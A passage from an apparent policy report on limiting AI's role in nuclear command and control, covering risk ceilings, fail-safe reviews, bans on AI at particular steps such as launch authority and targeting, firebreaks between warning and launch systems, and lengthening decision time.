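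This approach directly answers the argument that the judgments before the order are the decisive ones, because it counts errors at every step, whether or not a human makes the final decision. It would also apply to old equipment without AI.

A government would struggle to prove that it had met the ceiling. The table's starting point, one mistaken strike in a thousand years, is 10,000 times the ceiling. If the leader's behavior stayed the same, the officers could mistake at most one alarm in 100 million for a real attack. To show this from experience with 95 percent confidence, they would have to handle about 300 million alarms without an error, which would take three million years at 100 alarms a year. Analysts would instead have to test each safeguard separately and multiply the failure rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

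Saltini and Pan admit that these methods deal poorly with human error and organizational culture, but argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also thinks the methods could reveal overlooked paths to nuclear war, but sees significant challenges in transferring them from engineering. RAND found no consistently used American method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, so the United States would be starting almost from nothing. The main value of a ceiling would be to make officials write down their assumptions, including that their safeguards are independent.

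### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent and unauthorized use. It covers rogue crews and intruders as well as false warnings, and it doesn't need to produce a numerical result.

Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions earlier reviews relied on, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

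The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes tests that such a review could use. Examiners would try the software on the kind of data it would receive in service, and watch how operators used it when they were tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the software and see whether the operators noticed. These tests could measure how operators' trust in the software grows, but a president would probably never take part.

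A review can't force a government to act, and most of its findings would be secret. Commercial AI also changes much faster than nuclear equipment, so a review every few years could quickly become outdated. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Regular reports would help keep the information current, but governments would have to let the auditors see some of their most closely guarded systems.

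### Limits at particular steps

Governments could also allow AI at some steps and forbid it at others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advises against it. Kimball goes further and wants governments to keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and to ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, both in advance and during a war.

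Klare and Liang propose a "firebreak" between the systems that detect an attack and those that authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to carry the results from one to the other, so a software fault or intruder in the warning system could not set off a launch by itself.

But a person can carry a false warning across the gap as easily as a true one. The paper's reasoning implies that someone who merely passes on a computer's conclusion adds little protection. The firebreak would be much more useful if this person could see the original sensor data, had time to examine them and could refuse to pass the warning on.

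Two specialists from a US-China dialogue have suggested limits that both governments might accept. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Such an attack could cut off the information officers need to assess warnings, so her rule would protect the judgments made before an order without restricting the software those officers use.

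Russia may be more open to such limits than its earlier statements suggested. Kimball quotes Russia's May 2026 report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as assigning human involvement and judgment "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. This wording is firmer than the missile commander's 2024 remark that replacing humans was currently impractical, but it doesn't name any steps. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn such broad principles into operational safeguards.

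### More time to decide

Barrett and colleagues modeled two ways of reducing the risk of a mistaken launch. The United States and Russia could keep their missile submarines farther from each other's borders, which would leave more time to decide how to respond to an apparent attack. They could also lower their alert levels part of the time. Both measures reduced the risk in the model. Kimball goes further, arguing that nuclear-armed states should move away from plans for prompt retaliation altogether.

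Extra time can improve several steps at once. Suppose officers resolve half of the remaining false alarms every three minutes. Six more minutes would then cut the number that reach the leader to a quarter. If the leader also used the time to ask questions, and struck on 10 percent of false warnings instead of 30 percent, the risk in the sixfold example would fall from 0.006 to 0.0005 a year, which is half the starting risk even with the worse software.

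A country that is slower to respond might be more tempting to attack. Baum and colleagues note that high alert is widely thought to strengthen deterrence but also makes an accidental launch more likely. The best level of alert depends on which danger is greater, and they don't claim to know. Barrett and colleagues likewise want more analysis of deliberate war before anyone adopts their measures. Keeping submarines at a distance would also be hard to verify, because navies work hard to hide them. A country that relies mainly on submarines to retaliate has the least to lose from waiting.
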